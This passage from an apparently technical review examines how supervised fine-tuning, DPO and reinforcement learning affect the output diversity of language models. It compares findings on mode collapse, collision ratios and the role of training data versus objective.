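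The shares in the paper's text are lower than the ones that this calculation gives when applied to the averages in its appendix.

| Task | Real narrowing, according to the text | Think, from the appendix | Instruct, from the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| Three math tasks | 57–64% | 70–71% | 60–70% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| HumanEval (programs) | under 10% | – | 10% |

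The text's figures may average over other checkpoints, but on MBPP the two calculations lead to different conclusions about whether most of the loss was harmful. The HumanEval figure is also unreliable, because the diversity of the base model's correct answers comes from a few easy problems. The model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts.

Narrowing makes it less useful to sample several answers and take a majority vote. On GSM8K, the base model gets 56% right on the first attempt and 80% by majority vote. Think gets 93% either way, so it is still the better model here. A fairer comparison uses models with similar accuracy. On algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and the math version of RL-Zero both get about 49% right on the first attempt. RL-Zero's correct answers are twice as varied, and voting raises its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for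 Think.

On story writing, which has no single correct answer, both finished assistants were 63% less diverse than the base model, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### Two conclusions about the data

Karouzos and colleagues write in their abstract that "diversity collapse is determined during training by data composition". Their discussion section is more cautious. There they write that data determines when and how sharply a model loses diversity but not where it ends up, because Think and Instruct finished at almost the same level. They call this level a floor and write that moving it appears to require changes to the algorithm.

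The first conclusion has good support at the supervised stage. Instruct's gain of 24 points came from supervised data that differed in sources, format and mix of tasks. Something in the data mattered, but the study doesn't show which of these differences did. The evidence is much weaker for preference training. The two DPO runs started from different checkpoints and used different pairs, so either could have caused the difference between −4 and −23. The team thinks the starting checkpoint mattered more. Nobody ran either set of pairs on the other checkpoint, and the study doesn't measure whether either set favors typical text.

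The evidence for a floor comes from two lineages, which ended at 38% and 34%. They aren't independent, because Instruct inherits Think's supervised training and both share a base model, a pool of preference prompts and the reinforcement learning stage. These averages also hide differences between tasks. Think kept 62% of its diversity on geometry problems but only 22% on contested questions, so any floor differs from task to task.

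Other results show that new data can change the final level without a change in objective. ReDiPO got more distinct answers from an OLMo-3-7B instruct model using only new preference pairs and standard DPO. Its measure and prompts were different, but it started from an already collapsed assistant, which is where a floor should hold.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* shows that data can also reduce diversity. When its supervised training used human-written news summaries, Llama 3.1 8B ended with a mean embedding distance of about 0.3 under every objective. In another version, summaries written by a larger Llama model served as both the supervised examples and the preferred response in every pair. The distance then fell to between 0.06 and 0.07 for DPO and the other methods that train on a fixed dataset. DPO's final distance differed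 by a factor of four or five between the two versions, even though β was 0.1 in both. The summaries did improve, with DPO's win rate against human references rising from 57% to 79%.

RL-Zero is the only remaining evidence that the algorithm has to change. It skips the supervised data, the preference data and the DPO loss, so it can't show which omission made the difference. It also produces a much weaker assistant. On IFEval, the RL-Zero models satisfied the constraints in about half of the prompts, compared with 79% for Think, and judges rated their stories about the same as the base model's.

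### Why RL-Zero kept its variety

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, although it trains with no KL penalty and weak regularization is supposed to produce narrow targets. Karouzos and colleagues mention removing the penalty as one way to shift the floor, but this can't explain the result, since Think and Instruct also went through reinforcement learning without a penalty. With the same kind of reward and no penalty, diversity rose by 4 points in one lineage and fell by 5 and 7 in the others.

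The theory doesn't predict collapse in every case either. A small β exaggerates differences in reward, but here all correct answers earn the same reward. With no penalty at all, a model that always uses one method scores the same as a model that uses ten, as long as neither makes mistakes.

The RL-Zero models were also far from fully optimizing their correctness reward. A model that had done so would make no errors on problems it could solve. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61% right on the first attempt, and the base model got 56%. Training had hardly changed them on this task, so it is unsurprising that their diversity hardly changed.

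The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which the more common of two correct answers grows faster, also has little effect on a lightly trained model. Suppose two correct methods start at 35% and 21%, a ratio of 1.7, with errors making up the rest. In their idealized equation, the ratio is still about 1.7 when accuracy reaches 61%, but it is about 2.8 by the time accuracy reaches Think's 93%.

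It is more informative to look at tasks where RL-Zero did change.

- A version that trained on code for longer raised its first-attempt success on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its correct programs had a distance of 0.124 on an embedding model for code, almost the same as Think's 0.126.
- The version with general rewards improved most on open-ended instructions, where a judge preferred it to the base model 77% of the time. It kept only 49% of the base model's diversity there, close to Think's 46%.
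- The version with instruction-following rewards went from 45% to 60% on IFEval, and its answers became more varied, from 0.349 to 0.397. The distance between answers that met the constraints also rose.

The first two cases suggest that RL-Zero loses variety when it becomes good at something, even without supervised data or preference pairs. The third case points the other way, which fits the argument about ties, because answers with completely different content can meet the same constraints and earn the full reward. The same model still lost about 45% of its diversity on open-ended instructions, where judges preferred the base model two times out of three.

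The 93% therefore mainly reflects how little these models had changed on most of the 15 tasks. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can produce a good assistant that keeps a base model's variety.

### Supervised training copies the variety of its data

The supervised stage is where data alone could plausibly be enough. The supervised loss is the average of −log q(y|x) over the written answers, where q is the model. If the answers come from a distribution p, this average equals

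H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the model, so the loss is lowest when q equals p. If 30% of the example metaphors compare time to a river, the model with the lowest loss does so 30% of the time. The model's earlier preferences don't affect this optimum, and the loss has no β.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* builds a test on this. It uses the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same:

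C(p) = Σ p(a)²

The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by that of the data. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as its data, a higher ratio means mode collapse, and a lower one means the model is too varied. For data split 60/40 between two answers, C is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A model that answers 90/10 has a C of 0.82 and a ratio of 1.58.

A model with too little training data can err in either direction. If b is the average error in the model's probabilities, the expected gap in collision probability is

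variance between runs + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a) · b(a)

The first two terms are never negative, so they push towards collapse, but the third can have either sign. In the example, a model stuck at 90/10 has errors of +0.3 and −0.3. Its second term is 0.18 and its third is 0.12, and together they make up the gap of 0.30. For a model stuck at 50/50, the second term is 0.02 and the third is −0.04, so the model is slightly too varied. The starting model therefore matters when data are scarce, but its influence fades as data accumulate.

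The paper also proves that the gap can't be larger than the square root of KL(p ‖ q), the quantity that supervised training reduces. The bound is loose. In the 90/10 example it allows a gap of 0.56, nearly twice the real one, and it guarantees a gap below 0.05 only if the divergence is below 0.0025. Still, a model that fits its data almost perfectly can't be badly collapsed relative to that data.

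In the first test, four small Gemma and Qwen models learned to answer like the respondents to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with typical collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough survey answers, all four came close to 1. The second test used human solutions to programming problems and measured how similar the programs' structures were. The ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1.

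A preference objective behaves differently because its optimum isn't the distribution that the data came from. The table shows where each kind of training leads with unlimited data, using the earlier example of a reference model that gives A 90% and people who split 60/40.

| Training | Data | Final share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Answers written by people, 60/40 | 60% |
| Supervised | Answers from a teacher that always gives A | 100% |
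| DPO, β = 1 | Preferences, 60/40 | 93% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | Preferences, 60/40 | 99.8% |

More preference pairs bring the model closer to the last two figures rather than to 60%. In supervised training, more data helps if it comes from people and hurts if it comes from a narrow teacher.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this second effect in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They built training sets of about 200,000 short synthetic stories each, some spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics and others over 8, 12 or 23 personas. They then ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a 2.5-billion-parameter model and used a language model to label the topics and personas in the fine-tuned models' stories. Models trained on more varied sets wrote more varied stories. The size of the sets, the loss and the starting model stayed the same, so this is a cleaner experiment than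 the comparison of Think with Instruct.

Springer and colleagues also found that models that fitted an ordinary instruction dataset better wrote less varied stories, and that adding more examples from that dataset reduced variety further. The same formula explains both this and the opposite survey result, because more data brings a model closer to the source of its training data. Survey answers from thousands of people are more varied than the starting model's answers, while typical assistant data are less varied than a base model's output. This may also explain why larger instruct models, which fit the same narrow data more closely, are often less varied than smaller ones.

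Their own remedy changes more than the data. During pretraining, the model learns to write short tags, such as a topic or a location, before each piece of text. In post-training, it learns to base its answers on the tags, but the loss excludes the tags themselves, so the model keeps choosing them roughly as it did after pretraining. The 2.5-billion-parameter model recovered about 85% of the story diversity lost in ordinary fine-tuning, and its benchmark scores stayed within about a point. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model was pretrained without tags or didn't write them before each answer. This makes the method hard to apply to a model that has already been pretrained.

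Supervised data can therefore set a model's variety quite precisely, but it has limits as a repair for mode collapse. It needs a source that is both good and varied in the right way, and many prompts in an assistant's training set come with a single answer. The collision ratio also doesn't measure which answers are common, so a model that answers 40/60 where people answer 60/40 has a perfect ratio of 1. Later training stages can undo the gain. Instruct gained 24 points from its broader supervised data, then lost 28 during DPO and reinforcement learning.

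### No experiment combines corrected labels with a new objective

To separate the two explanations for preference training, an experiment would have to test every combination of labels and objective. None of the studies discussed so far trains a model on typicality-corrected labels under any objective. The closest ones change the following.

| Study | Preference data | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | Same pairs | DPO and Soft Preference Learning |
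| Samuel and colleagues | Quality-ranked pairs and pairs that favor unusual answers | Standard DPO |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Two sets of pairs, each with its own starting checkpoint | Same stages |
| *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* | Human preferences and pairs won by a teacher model | Five preference objectives |

The domain-shift study's design suits the question in that it runs several objectives on several kinds of data. But the data differ in subject and author, not in how strongly the labels reward familiar text. The supervised examples also change along with the preference pairs, so either could have caused the collapse to 0.06. The study reports diversity for only one model and one task.

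Its teacher-generated pairs are, if anything, the opposite of corrected labels. The teacher's summary wins every comparison, whether or not a reader would prefer it, so the labels reward one model's style. When the study trained on human preferences from the original domain and no news summaries, diversity depended heavily on the objective. With a single teacher behind all the data, the methods that train on a fixed dataset all converged on the same narrow range of outputs. This suggests that the objective matters most when the data still contain some variety, but the study didn't set out to test that, and its two kinds of data differ in too many other ways to settle it.
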